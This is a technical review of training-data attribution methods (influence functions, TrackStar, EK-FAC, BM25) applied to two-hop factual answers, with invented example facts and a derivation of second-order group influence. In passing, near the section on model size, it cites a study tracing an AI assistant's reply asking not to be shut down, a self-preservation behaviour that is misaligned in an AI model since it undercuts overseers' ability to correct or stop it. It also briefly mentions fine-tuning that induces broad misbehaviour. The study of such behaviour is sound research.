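A document scores well if the layer receives similar inputs for the document and the question, and if similar changes to the layer's output would improve both predictions. The values below are invented, and each row uses the layer where that document fits the question best.

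| Document | Similarity of inputs | Similarity of output changes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hay was born in Showing. | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Pim was born in Showing. | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Russ is married to Hay. | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Russ is allergic to walnuts. | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

In this example, the first-hop document and the question both mention Russ, but the document ranks below the answer decoy because predicting the word "Hay" requires a different change from preparing to look up Hay's birthplace. If the network used the same internal vector for both, the output similarity might be 0.8 and the two premise documents would tie. Experiments are needed to tell which case is closer to the truth, but Shi's suggestion that ordinary fine-tuning stores a fact as a word to output, rather than as an entity the model can look up, points towards the lower similarity.

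Where the network stores each fact also matters. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied this by fine-tuning the language model OLMo-7b on a new fact that it had to combine with one it had already learned. In their First-hop dataset, the model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and has to complete a sentence about the language people in his city speak. In their Second-hop dataset, it learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and has to name the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple.

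The correct completion moved up the model's ranking of possible answers in both datasets during fine-tuning. The Second-hop result is surprising because Zhang and colleagues' small models could not use a second fact they had seen only on its own. A better average rank is a much weaker result than a correct answer, but it suggests that a natural first fact followed by an invented second one is worth trying.

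Feng and colleagues divide the network's components into three groups by role. Informative components store the new fact as changes to their weights. Upstream components process the prompt and pass on what is needed to retrieve the fact, and downstream components turn the retrieved fact into the answer. To find informative components, the researchers copy fine-tuned weights into the original model one component at a time and measure how much the correct answer's score rises, using a linear approximation to save computation.

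They found that the model learns a fact in both early and late layers, and that the two copies are useful for different questions. Fine-tuning only the early layers let the model use a new first fact but not a new second fact. Fine-tuning only the late layers had the opposite result. This fits Johnston and colleagues' explanation, since the model has to find the bridge entity before it can look up anything about that entity.

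Attribution experiments should therefore include all layers. Using only late layers would probably miss the first-hop document, and using only early layers would miss the second-hop document. Chang and colleagues note that several earlier methods used only a subset of layers. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* found that influence was spread about evenly across layers on average, with the middle layers responding to more abstract patterns and the lowest and highest layers staying closer to the actual words. That average is weak evidence about a single first-hop document, whose useful effect may be confined to a few layers.

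Using every layer could also cause problems. In the late layers, "Russ is married to Hay" trains the model to output "Hay" when the text is about Russ. When the question is about Russ's spouse, this makes the wrong answer "Hay" more likely and the correct answer "Showing" less likely. The late layers might therefore give the first-hop document a negative score that partly cancels the positive score from the early layers. This is conjecture, but it agrees with Shi's finding that fine-tuned models often replied with the bridge entity when they got a composed question wrong.

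The experimenter can check for such cancellation by recording each layer's score before adding them up. EK-FAC allows this directly, but TrackStar only allows it by block, because Chang and colleagues projected their 32 layers in eight blocks of four. If a first-hop document had a high score in the early blocks and a negative one in the late blocks, the method would have detected it, but the total would hide this.

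Feng and colleagues also found that four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters failed to use new facts if all the facts came after their implications in training. They propose that a model learns how to extract facts by reading implications of facts it already knows. The influence formula assumes that training ends at the same minimum whatever the order of the documents, so it can't represent the effect of order. An experimenter should fix the document order or average over several, and shouldn't expect the scores to explain a failure caused by the order.

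### Word order

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* reports that a training text had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. Influence fell to nearly zero when the order was reversed. A language model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so "Hay was born in Showing" trains it to produce "Showing" from "Hay". Rewording the fact as "Showing is the birthplace of Hay" trains it to produce "Hay" from "Showing" instead.

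The second-hop document fits this pattern well. It contains "was born in", which the composed question echoes, followed by the answer. The first-hop document starts with the subject of the question but contains nothing related to the completion, unless the method somehow detects the link from Hay to Showing. Taken literally, the finding implies that the first-hop document would have no significant influence. However, the finding comes from texts that relate directly to a prompt and its completion, so it may not extend to a document that supplies only an intermediate step.

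A low score for a reversed document may be correct. Given what Berglund and colleagues point out about reversed facts, "Showing is the birthplace of Hay" may have no effect on the answer to the composed question. This makes reversed documents useful as a control. The experimenter can write one or both facts backwards in a separate set of chains. If retraining shows that the reversed documents have no effect, a good gradient method should give them low scores. BM25 ignores word order, so it would score a reversed document much like the original if they had the same words and length.

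### Confident predictions

Gradients also shrink on words that the model already predicts well, and a successful two-hop test requires the model to predict both facts well. To see where the shrinkage comes from, let zᵢ be the model's raw score for token i, pᵢ its probability, and y the correct token, with probability p. The usual loss is −log p, and its derivatives are

∂L/∂z_y = −(1 − p) for the correct token, and ∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ for every other token.

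The other tokens split the remaining probability, 1 − p, so each pᵢ is (1 − p) × rᵢ, where rᵢ is token i's share. Every derivative therefore contains the factor 1 − p. At p = 0.99, this factor shrinks the gradient to one hundredth of what it would otherwise be.

Yu and colleagues replace the loss with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. Its derivatives are −1 for the correct token and rᵢ for the others, so

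gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds.

The two gradients point in the same direction for any one token. With the negative log-odds, the length of the vector of derivatives stays between 1 and √2, however confident the model is.

This changes which words dominate within a document. Suppose the model gives the last four words of "Hay was born in Showing" probabilities of 0.3, 0.6, 0.95 and 0.99. Their factors are 0.7, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.01, so "Showing", the word that states the fact, supplies less than 1% of the total. With the negative log-odds, all four words count equally, so its share is 25%. TrackStar's equal-length gradients don't solve this, because they rescale the whole document's gradient without changing the balance between its words.

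Yu and colleagues compare the usual loss with the negative log-odds on a document that states an invented rule for sorting objects into queues. With the usual loss, the highest-scoring words were irrelevant item names, and the document ranked 1,499th of 1,500. With the negative log-odds, the words that gave the outcome scored highest, and the document ranked 12th. They also average only the highest-scoring tokens of each document, ten in most experiments, so that filler words don't dilute the average.

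Yu and colleagues improved the results by leaving each token's confidence factor out of the log-odds gradient. Chang and colleagues appear to disagree because they found that log-odds gradients did no better than loss gradients, but they multiplied each token's log-odds gradient by its confidence factor, which turns it back into the loss gradient. TRAK also includes the factor, as a single average for the whole document, and Chang and colleagues found that this version did far worse than applying the factor token by token.

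In theory, the inverse Hessian should undo much of the shrinkage. For a single parameter equal to the log-odds of "Hay" after "Russ is married to", the gradient of the loss has size 1 − p and the curvature is p(1 − p). Dividing the gradient by the curvature gives 1/p, which is close to 1 for a confident model. With damping of λ = 0.1, however, the result is only about 0.09 at p = 0.99 and 0.01 at p = 0.999. TRAK also loses the cancellation, because Park and colleagues omitted p(1 − p) from the curvature term of the formula they adapted, after finding that it made little difference, but kept the 1 − p outside.

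The confidence factor can make either premise document rank low. If the model gives "Hay" a probability of 0.999 in the first-hop document and "Showing" a probability of 0.9 in the second-hop document, the factors are 0.001 and 0.1, and a method without a good curvature correction would score the second-hop document a hundred times higher for that reason alone. The experimenter should record both probabilities for each chain and compare the two documents only when the probabilities are similar.

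The choice of loss also affects the choice of checkpoint. If a, b and the probability of each fact's key word all equal p, then each premise document's score with the usual loss is p × (1 − p). This score is zero before the model learns the facts, peaks at p = 0.5, and approaches zero again as the model comes to know them perfectly. With the negative log-odds, the score is p, so it keeps rising. Real training won't follow these formulas exactly, but it would be sensible to compute scores at several checkpoints with both losses. Chang and colleagues suspect the same kind of saturation in their results, where documents that stated very common facts ranked lower than expected.

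Averaging only the top tokens may not help both documents equally. In the sorting example, the words that gained were those that matched the answer to the query, and only the second-hop document has such a word. The method might therefore raise both "Hay was born in Showing" and "Pim was born in Showing" in the ranking without raising the marriage document. Yu and colleagues leave answers that draw on several documents to future work, so no result settles this.

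### A hypothesis to test

The shared answer word, the difference in layers and the word-order finding all suggest that gradient methods will usually rank the second-hop document above the first-hop document, even when the model needs both equally. There are reasons to doubt this hypothesis. Thousands of documents may train the model to produce a city after "was born in", and about 20 may end with the same city. The curvature correction reduces the credit for such common gradient directions, while few documents compete with one about Russ's marriage. The Dutch example from Chang and colleagues also shows that a document without the answer can rank first.

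Comparing the two documents' ranks on each question could refute the hypothesis. The comparison should use only chains where retraining shows that removing either document hurts about equally, and where both facts have the same number of paraphrases and similar confidence. If the hypothesis is right, the second-hop document will rank higher on clearly more than half of the questions. With 200 questions, chance alone would usually give a share between 43% and 57%. A share in that range would not support the hypothesis and would rule out a large advantage, while a share below 43% would show that the first-hop document has the advantage.

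If the second-hop document ranks higher, the experimenter still needs to subtract the answer decoy's score from its score, which leaves the part that depends on Hay. The experimenter can adjust the first-hop document's score in the same way by subtracting the score of "Russ is allergic to walnuts". If the remainders are about equal, the second-hop document ranks higher because it matches the answer, not because the method detects its fact better.

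The looped model in the main test has no separate early and late copies of a fact, so a real difference might not show up in it. This comparison therefore also needs an ordinary transformer. The two datasets of Feng and colleagues would suit it, since each has one new fact with a known document. If the hypothesis is right, the new documents in the Second-hop dataset should rank better than those in the First-hop dataset. The relations in the two datasets differ, which might also affect the ranks, so it would be better to test several relations of each kind than one.

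Model size could also affect the result. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* compares the texts that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, all of the top 20 texts shared short strings of words with the exchange but had little to do with its meaning. For a 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts shared few words with the exchange but had related themes, such as a struggle to survive. If this pattern holds for facts, influence scores from a small model would overstate the lead of the document that contains the answer over the first-hop document, while scores from a large model might capture more of the first-hop document's contribution.

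## What fact-tracing experiments show so far

Four arXiv searches on 4 December 2026 found no experiment that ranks both premise documents for a latent two-hop answer. One may exist elsewhere, or be described in terms that the searches missed. A likely reason is that the experiment needs a model that combines facts from separate documents, and Balesni and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce one. Simply adding composed questions to an existing fact-tracing benchmark would probably yield very few correct answers to trace.

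The closest evidence comes from questions that a single document can answer, and from arithmetic and grammar tests in which the influential text usually does not contain the answer.

### Finding one fact among millions of sentences

Chang and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They took 5,415 facts from T-REx, a collection of triples such as "Carleton College, country, USA", and turned each into a sentence for their 8-billion-parameter model to complete. Each fact had an average of 2.5 supporting sentences among 19.6 million candidates. TrackStar ranked at least one of them in its top ten for 49.6% of the facts. BM25 did so for 77.3%, and Gecko, an embedding model, for 79.4%.

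If a method found each premise document as often as it found a supporting sentence in T-REx, and found the two independently, joint recall at 10 would be about 25% for TrackStar and 60% for BM25. Both figures are probably optimistic, because a supporting sentence in T-REx states the whole fact, while a premise document names only one of the two entities in the composed fact. Most T-REx facts also had more than one supporting sentence that the method could find.

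BM25's lead does not extend to influence on the model. In the earlier comparison of supporting and influential text, one training step on TrackStar's sentences raised the probability of the correct answer about twice as much as a step on BM25's. Gecko was the best at finding supporting text, but its sentences raised that probability by 0.31%, even less than BM25's did.

Results also depend heavily on the number of candidates. Earlier tests of TRAK on this kind of data gave each question only about 300 wrong candidates. When Chang and colleagues repeated the small test, TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401, similar to Park and colleagues' result. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, the score fell to 0.001, and training on the sentences TRAK ranked highest slightly lowered the probability of the correct answer.

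Chang and colleagues mainly blame TRAK's choice of gradient, its use of one confidence factor for a whole document, and the unequal lengths of its gradients. Scaling all gradients to the same length raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.064 to 0.266 in a plain gradient comparison with no other correction.

The main two-hop test would have about 314,000 candidates, counting the single facts and the composed examples. This is roughly a thousand times as many as in the small test and a sixtieth as many as in the large one. TRAK's performance on a few hundred hand-picked candidates would therefore be a poor guide to its performance on the main test, and the experimenter should rank the whole training set.

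Chang and colleagues also searched all 365 million passages in the model's training data. BM25 ranked a supporting passage in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, Gecko for 82.6% and TrackStar for 51.5%. TrackStar's passages again raised the answer's probability the most, by 2.11%, compared with 0.83% for BM25's. Some passages were as long as 2,048 tokens, and long passages tend to have large gradients, so TrackStar often returned long, irrelevant ones when the gradients were not scaled to the same length.

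The planted documents are probably an easier test than real ones. The document about Russ's marriage is only five words long, so its gradient isn't mixed with those of unrelated content. In a real corpus, the marriage might take up one clause of a long article, and its gradient would be mixed with those of everything else in the article.

Experiments on real passages also need labels showing which passages support a fact. Chang and colleagues assigned these with an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. This would be a risky way to label premise documents. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026), a study of systems that retrieve text while answering, reports that an entailment model given the answer to a two-hop question could not reliably identify the paragraph containing that answer, because the statement being checked required both hops. A benchmark labeled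 this way could count a correctly found first-hop document as a mistake. Planted documents don't need such labels because the experimenter already knows which facts they contain.

### What TrackStar found instead of the fact

Many of TrackStar's top passages did not state the fact. For facts mentioned 100 to 1,000 times in the training text, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of one of the two names in the fact. Overall, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer's name.

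This only weakly supports the hypothesis that gradient methods favour the second-hop document, because passages that state the whole fact normally contain the answer's name too, and the 62% appears to include those passages.

For a query about Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language, the top-ranked passage was about his birthplace. Chang and colleagues include this example among what they call only "some cases" of multi-step reasoning. It suggests that a gradient method can rank something like a first-hop document first in a very large corpus, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

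Another of their examples suggests a simpler explanation. The model correctly completed a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died by naming Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu, who teaches political science in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on associations between names and nationalities when it doesn't know the person. "Dutch" could be the same kind of guess, since van Scheltema is a recognizably Dutch name. Invented names such as Russ and Showing remove most of these associations.

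In their main results, Chang and colleagues traced the correct answer even for the 1,592 of 5,415 facts where the model would have given a different one. When they traced the model's own wrong answers, 28.5% had supporting passages, often because the answer was also acceptable. For example, the model's answer for Ricky Gervais was "actor", while the dataset had "comedian". A far larger share of the passages only partly matched the names, which suggests that the model was guessing from incomplete information.

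A two-hop test should trace only the correct answers that the model actually gives. The loss on the correct answer, "Showing", has a gradient even if the model would have answered "Kestrel", so every method will return a ranking. But that ranking wouldn't show whether the method can recover the documents behind a two-hop answer the model got right.

### Paraphrases and distractors

Yu and colleagues' testbed is closer to the proposed design because they planted every fact themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. In the invented-function task, they taught the model 50 functions with 1 to 50 documents each, and trained with three seeds. For a function with N documents, they measured the share of those documents that a method ranked in its top N.

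With one document per function, TRAK found about 90% of them and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 documents per function, TRAK's share fell below 10% and EK-FAC's fell to 45%. The other gradient methods never found more than 35%. A random ranking would find 2%. Yu and colleagues then added one distractor for every document about a function. This brought TRAK's scores close to zero for every N and lowered EK-FAC's. The number of different facts mattered much less.

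The decline with more paraphrases is less worrying for a two-hop test than it might seem. If EK-FAC places about 22 of 50 documents about Hay's birthplace in its top 50, an investigator has found the birthplace, and a test that treats all copies of a fact as one unit would count this as a success.

Distractors are a more serious problem, because TRAK failed even when each function had only one document. The distractors had the same format as the test question, and a two-hop training set contains plenty of such text, including the question about Orla's dentist and the composed questions from other chains. Standard TRAK might rank these above both premise documents.

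Changing the loss and how the methods averaged over tokens recovered most of the performance they had lost. With 50 documents per function and distractors, a plain comparison of gradients found 1% of the correct documents. Scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%, using log-odds gradients alone raised it to 35%, and combining the two changes raised it to 100%. Averaged over all settings, the combination added 35 percentage points for TrackStar and 72 for the plain comparison, with gains for the other four methods in between.

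A gradient can contain the necessary information even when the standard score doesn't reflect it. If a method missed the first-hop document with its usual settings, its gradients could still contain information about that document.

Yu and colleagues also tested their two changes, log-odds gradients and top-token selection, by retraining. They removed the highest-ranked documents from another fact-tracing dataset, retrained with eight seeds and measured how far accuracy fell. When they removed the most documents, log-odds gradients increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Top-token selection made a difference of at most six points, so log-odds gradients seem to be the more dependable improvement.

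For two-hop answers, however, this kind of test could be badly misleading, because the model needs both documents and its accuracy collapses when either is removed. A method that always found the second-hop document and never the first would cause about as large a fall as one that found both. The fall can show that a method found at least one essential document, but the experimenter needs joint recall to know whether it found both.

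### The "compositional" rules in CATT

Yu and colleagues describe the second task in their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) as compositional, but it doesn't appear to test pairs of documents. Each rule assigns objects in a category to a named queue if they have a certain attribute. For example, a rule might send stalled vehicles to the Birch queue. The test question describes a new object of the same category with a different mix of attributes, and the model has to apply the rule.

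Here the model combines a rule from training with details from the question. One document can state the whole rule, so a method doesn't need to find two different facts to succeed. Even so, no gradient method with standard settings found more than 32% of the correct documents.

Splitting a rule across two documents would be easy. One could state that a brundle is a vehicle, and the other that stalled vehicles go to the Birch queue. The question would be where a stalled brundle goes. An ordinary model might well fail to answer it, because the two invented facts are again in separate documents.

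The existing task may already have a hidden first step. If the question describes a stalled tram without saying that a tram is a vehicle, the model has to supply that fact itself. It would have learned the fact in pretraining, from documents that the benchmark does not rank. The task would then resemble a chain with a natural first fact and an invented second one, but it could still measure only whether a method recovers the second-hop document.

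### Arithmetic and the missing intermediate answers

A first-hop document doesn't contain the answer, so tests where influential text also lacks it are especially relevant. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents for two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as "(7 − 4) × 7".

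The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. These figures include questions the models answered incorrectly, because Ruis and colleagues deliberately chose factual questions of which each model got half wrong. The answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared in the top 500, even when other documents in the sample contained them. The answers to the intermediate steps were usually missing too.

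This result looks discouraging for two-hop answers. In "(7 − 4) × 7", the intermediate result 3 corresponds to Hay, and documents containing that step did not rank highly. This happened even though the models wrote out their steps and Ruis and colleagues traced the whole reply, an advantage the method would not have with a latent answer.

But the comparison is weak, because a model can work out 7 − 4 from general knowledge of subtraction, whereas it has no similar way to work out whom Russ married. If a model answers the composed question by combining facts, it must have learned about the marriage from some document, and removing every document that contains that fact should change the answer.

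They also found, perhaps more usefully, that in most of the mathematical tasks, a document that influenced one calculation tended to influence others that needed the same procedure. The factual questions, by contrast, relied mostly on separate sets of documents. A two-hop question seems to involve both kinds of knowledge, because the model needs the facts about Russ and Hay and the general skill of looking up one fact after another.

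Composed examples from other chains might outrank both premise documents. In the symbolic data of Zhang and colleagues, each pair of relations appears in about seven composed training examples. If all seven ranked first, joint recall at 2 would be zero, but joint recall at 10 could still be perfect. But the derivation of influence functions suggests that such examples may score too low, because the method can miss a new skill forming during training. Experimenters should therefore report where the composed examples rank.

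If composed examples do rank highly, the experimenter could try to correct for this by subtracting each document's average score over other questions with the same two relations. Composed examples that help with all of these questions would lose most of their advantage, while "Russ is married to Hay" should keep most of its score because it matters to only one question.

### Grammar learned from indirect evidence

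Experiments on grammar provide stronger evidence that influence functions can find indirectly useful text. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five models of 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They studied 15 grammatical patterns, including agreement between words such as "themselves" and the nouns they refer to. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that directly contain it, ranked the rest with EK-FAC, and took the top 60,000 as indirect evidence.

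They then retrained each model without those sentences. For every pattern in every model, accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of matching length and similar word frequency. The extra fall ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points when they removed another pattern's evidence.

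Like first-hop documents, these sentences support a result without containing it. The experiment is therefore evidence that influence functions can find text that doesn't state the answer. Word matching doesn't explain this finding. Sentences that BM25 selected had about twice the word overlap with the test sentences, yet removing them did less damage.

However, a group of 60,000 sentences is about 2.5% of the training text. A sentence ranked 5,000th would still count as found, whereas a first-hop document at that rank would count as a failure in the two-hop test. Dai and colleagues also warn that influence functions may miss redundant groups, whose effect appears only after every member is removed. Paraphrases of a single premise fact are such a group.

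Their ranking also combined 307 to 462 pairs of test sentences for each pattern, whereas someone tracing a two-hop answer starts with one question. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that tracing a single example biases influence functions towards text with similar wording. Averaging the gradient over several wordings of the composed question might reduce this bias.

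Kowal and colleagues propose tracing a model's internal direction for a concept back to training data, instead of tracing a particular output. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on data such as bad medical advice and insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Removing the data that their method ranked highest reduced this behaviour more than removing the data chosen by ordinary influence functions. Their method took 1,170 seconds per 1,000 training examples, compared with 1,161 for influence functions.

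The same approach might help find first-hop documents, although this is conjecture. If a probe could detect Hay inside the model while it reads "Russ's spouse", the experimenter could look for the training documents that strengthen that signal. These should include "Russ is married to Hay" but not "Pim was born in Showing". However, the experimenter would have to know the bridge entity in advance, and the model would have to represent her in a form that the probe can detect. Johnston and colleagues found no clear sign of such a representation in their models.

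### Facts that survive the removal of their sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to check which sentences a fact depends on. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that support the facts under study, then kept only the facts that the first model had learned and the second had not. They assumed that each fact depends on specific examples rather than on interactions among examples, which limits what their results imply about pairs of documents.

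The removal lowered accuracy surprisingly little, from 20.5% to 17.3% on the 3,221 facts with enough support in the text. Of these, 261 met the condition for further study. The first model knew roughly 660 facts, so the second apparently still knew about 400 of them. Imperfect filtering and lucky guesses could explain many of these, but the model might have composed some of the answers from other facts. A model that can work out a fact from two others does not need a sentence that states it, so the selection rule would exclude that fact from the study.

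The design has a different problem with less common names. When an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, Sindlinger and colleagues also removed the sentences that named only that entity. If Russ and Showing were both rare, this would remove both premise documents. The second model would then lose the composed fact, so the fact would stay in the study. But the scoring counted only sentences that name both entities as hits, so both premise documents would count as misses.

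Under this scoring, at most 26% of the top ten sentences were correct for Wikipedia, and at most 35% for a corpus of other public texts. A two-hop version could keep the two models and count a removed sentence as correct if it states either premise.

The experiment also showed a problem with very short documents. About 22% of the top sentences, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", had no finite verb. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the scaling of all gradients to equal length, which gives a single name more weight when the sentence contains little else. That scaling was essential in Chang and colleagues' large test, so removing it isn't an obvious solution. Keeping premise documents and decoys the same length would be better, because neither would have this advantage.

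Evidence from prompts is more encouraging. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, the first-hop document received at least a third of the credit for a two-hop answer. But both documents were in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about tracing answers to training data.

### Why the studies disagree about BM25

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier fact-tracing tests reward methods for detecting shared words, so they added a version that uses paraphrasing to reduce the overlap between the question and the evidence. Yu and colleagues cite the resulting benchmark as a case where BM25 performs worse than influence functions.

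| Study | What counts as success | How BM25 compares |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Finding a sentence that states the fact | Ahead of TrackStar |
| Chang and colleagues | Raising the answer's probability with one training step | Behind TrackStar |
| Yu and colleagues | Finding documents about a function with a unique name | Strong, while most gradient methods are weak with the usual loss |
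| Jiao and colleagues | Finding evidence, with a version that reduces shared words | Behind influence functions, according to Yu and colleagues |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | Finding sentences with both entities, ranked by a contrast between answers | Behind the best influence method |
| Dai and colleagues | Choosing sentences whose removal lowers accuracy | Behind EK-FAC |

The studies disagree partly because they count different things as success. Supporting sentences usually repeat the names in the question and answer, which BM25 detects, but influential sentences may not.

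The choice of query also affects the results. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each sentence by its score for a correct statement minus its score for an incorrect one. For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", subtracting cancels BM25's score for "Paris" and leaves only the difference between "France" and "Germany". BM25 then cannot distinguish a sentence about both Paris and France from one that mentions only France. BM25 improved substantially when they ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

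This matters for any two-hop test that contrasts two answers. The word "Russ" appears in both queries, so subtracting the score for "Kestrel" from the score for "Showing" would cancel its contribution and leave BM25 with no basis for returning the first-hop document. An influence function might still find that document, because the marriage fact should make Showing more likely than Kestrel as the answer for Russ. A fair comparison would therefore also test BM25 on the ordinary query, which contains the question and the correct answer.

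In the grammar experiment, BM25 searched for the words in the test sentences, but those nouns and verbs often have little to do with the grammatical pattern. In CATT, by contrast, the vocabulary is informative because each function has a unique name.

Gradient methods may also sometimes lose to BM25 because of how they are implemented. In CATT, the same comparison of gradients found 1% or 100% of the correct documents, depending on the loss function and the averaging. A study in which BM25 beat one standard version of a gradient method would therefore not show that BM25 is better than gradient methods in general.

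The main two-hop test uses retraining to identify the chains where the model needs both premise documents, so the supporting documents are also influential. This removes one source of disagreement, but the experimenter still has to vary the names and report the two hops separately. *Verification Without Sufficiency* shows why a combined score is not enough. When the search used only the question, embedding similarity favoured the first-hop paragraph over the one with the answer, because the question contained the first paragraph's title. The difference almost disappeared with comparison questions, which name both entities.

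That preference is the opposite of the one suspected for gradient methods. If both preferences appeared in the same two-hop test, taking half of the candidates from each ranking might recover more pairs than using either ranking alone. Each approach should get the same total number of candidates, since two full lists would have an advantage simply from containing more documents.

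## Scoring two documents together with second-order influence

A ranking can put both premise documents near the top without showing that the two work together. An investigator could just as easily pair "Hay was born in Showing" with a decoy as with "Russ is married to Hay". A score for the pair could settle which documents belong together, but a well-known formula for scoring groups leaves out the kind of interaction that a two-hop answer depends on.

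### Adding up single scores

Influence functions normally score a group of documents by adding its members' scores. This rule follows from the first-order formula, in which each document shifts the parameters a little and the shifts add up. Adding scores should fail for groups of similar documents, such as paraphrases of one fact.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tried to make the rule fail. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, including spam emails and handwritten digits, and chose as many as 1,700 groups of training examples from each. The groups held 0.25% to 25% of the data, and most contained examples that were similar in some way. When they retrained the models without each group, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions were usually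 too small, sometimes by a lot.

This is good evidence for adding scores in logistic regression, but not much evidence about two-hop answers. A logistic regression model's raw prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs, so its parameters never multiply each other. Nothing in it corresponds to a model needing one fact in order to use another.

Koh and colleagues also show that the agreement is not guaranteed even for linear models. They generated 120 artificial data points, chose pairs of them, and constructed a test point for which the summed influence and a more accurate estimate could have opposite signs. They leave open whether the good results extend to neural networks.

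### The second-order formula for a group

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add a correction to the sum. The derivation is easier to follow if J is the total loss over all documents instead of the average, so that removing a document lowers its weight from 1 to 0. H is again the Hessian of J, and g_d is the gradient of the loss on document d. The first-order estimate of how far document d moved the parameters is then

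v_d = −H⁻¹g_d

and removing the document should move them by −v_d.

Now let U be a group that makes up a share p of the documents. Basu and colleagues raise the weight of every document in U by ε and lower the other weights so that the total stays the same. Setting ε to −1 removes the group. With c = 1/(1 − p), the new best parameters θ_ε satisfy

(1 − cpε) ∇J(θ_ε) + cε Σ ∇L(d, θ_ε) = 0

where the sum runs over the documents in U. The next step is to write θ_ε as θ + εθ₁ + ε²θ₂ and expand both gradients around θ. The terms in ε give

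Hθ₁ + c Σ g_d = 0, and so θ₁ = cV

where V is the sum of the v_d. Apart from the factor c, this is the additive rule. The terms in ε² give

Hθ₂ − cpHθ₁ + cH_U θ₁ = 0, and so θ₂ = c(pI − H⁻¹H_U)θ₁

where H_U is the group's own share of the curvature. The derivation drops one more term, which involves the third derivatives of J and which Basu and colleagues assume to be small. For removal, the parameters change by

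−θ₁ + θ₂ = −c² [(1 − 2p)V + H⁻¹H_U V]

The first term in the brackets is the sum of the single shifts, rescaled because the remaining documents now carry all the weight. The second term is new and accounts for the curvature that is lost with the removed group, which leaves the remaining loss flatter and makes the parameters move further than the sum predicts. This term includes products of one document's curvature and another's shift, so it can represent a dependence between the two.

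The theorem as printed adds θ₁ and θ₂, which gives the change from doubling the group's weight (ε = 1) rather than from removing the group. To compute the effect of removal, implementers can use the expanded version that Basu and colleagues use to select groups, which has the correct signs.

On linear models, the correction helped most with large groups. The researchers trained logistic regression on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and removed random groups of examples. When they removed half the data, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was more than 55% higher with the second-order formula than with the first-order one. At that size, 1 − 2p is zero, so the removal formula's prediction comes entirely from the new term. When every removed image showed the same digit, the correlation improved by at least 15% at all group sizes.

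The results for neural networks were much worse. Basu and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers on the same images and removed 10% to 50% of them. Both formulas underestimated the effects, and neither set of estimates correlated significantly with the results of retraining, though the second-order formula was marginally better. A two-hop test might go better because it removes only two of 314,000 documents. But removing a fact's only source can change the answer completely, and these approximations fail when the model changes too much.

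### The interaction between two documents

The group formula describes how the parameters change. For a two-hop answer, the experimenter needs the change in the answer's score, so it matters how the parameter change is converted into a score change.

Let F be the model's score for the answer "Showing". Let t₁ and t₂ be the weights of the first-hop and second-hop documents, each 1 in normal training and 0 after removal, and let R be the total loss on all other documents. The trained parameters satisfy

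∇R(θ) + t₁∇L₁(θ) + t₂∇L₂(θ) = 0

Differentiating with respect to t₁ gives ∂θ/∂t₁ = v₁, and likewise for t₂. Differentiating the first result again, this time with respect to t₂, gives

H × ∂²θ/∂t₁∂t₂ + H₂v₁ + H₁v₂ + T[v₁, v₂] = 0

H₁ and H₂ are the curvatures of the two documents' own losses, and T contains the third derivatives of the total loss. By the chain rule, the mixed second derivative of the answer's score is

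∂²F/∂t₁∂t₂ = v₁ᵀF″v₂ − ∇Fᵀ H⁻¹ (H₂v₁ + H₁v₂ + T[v₁, v₂])

where F″ is the Hessian of F. To second order, this equals the interaction that the four training runs measure.

The term v₁ᵀF″v₂ comes from the curvature of the answer's score. It is large when the parameter shift from one document changes how much the shift from the other raises that score. The rest of the interaction comes through the training loss, where one document changes how far the other moves the parameters.

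In the two-parameter model, F = a × b, v₁ is (1, 0) and v₂ is (0, 1) if each fact's strength is proportional to its document's weight. The additive rule predicts that removing both documents lowers F by 2, but F actually falls by 1. The mixed derivative of a × b is 1, and adding it gives the correct change, −1 − 1 + 1 = −1.

All of that correction comes from v₁ᵀF″v₂. The other part is zero because the marriage document's loss does not depend on b and the birthplace document's loss does not depend on a.

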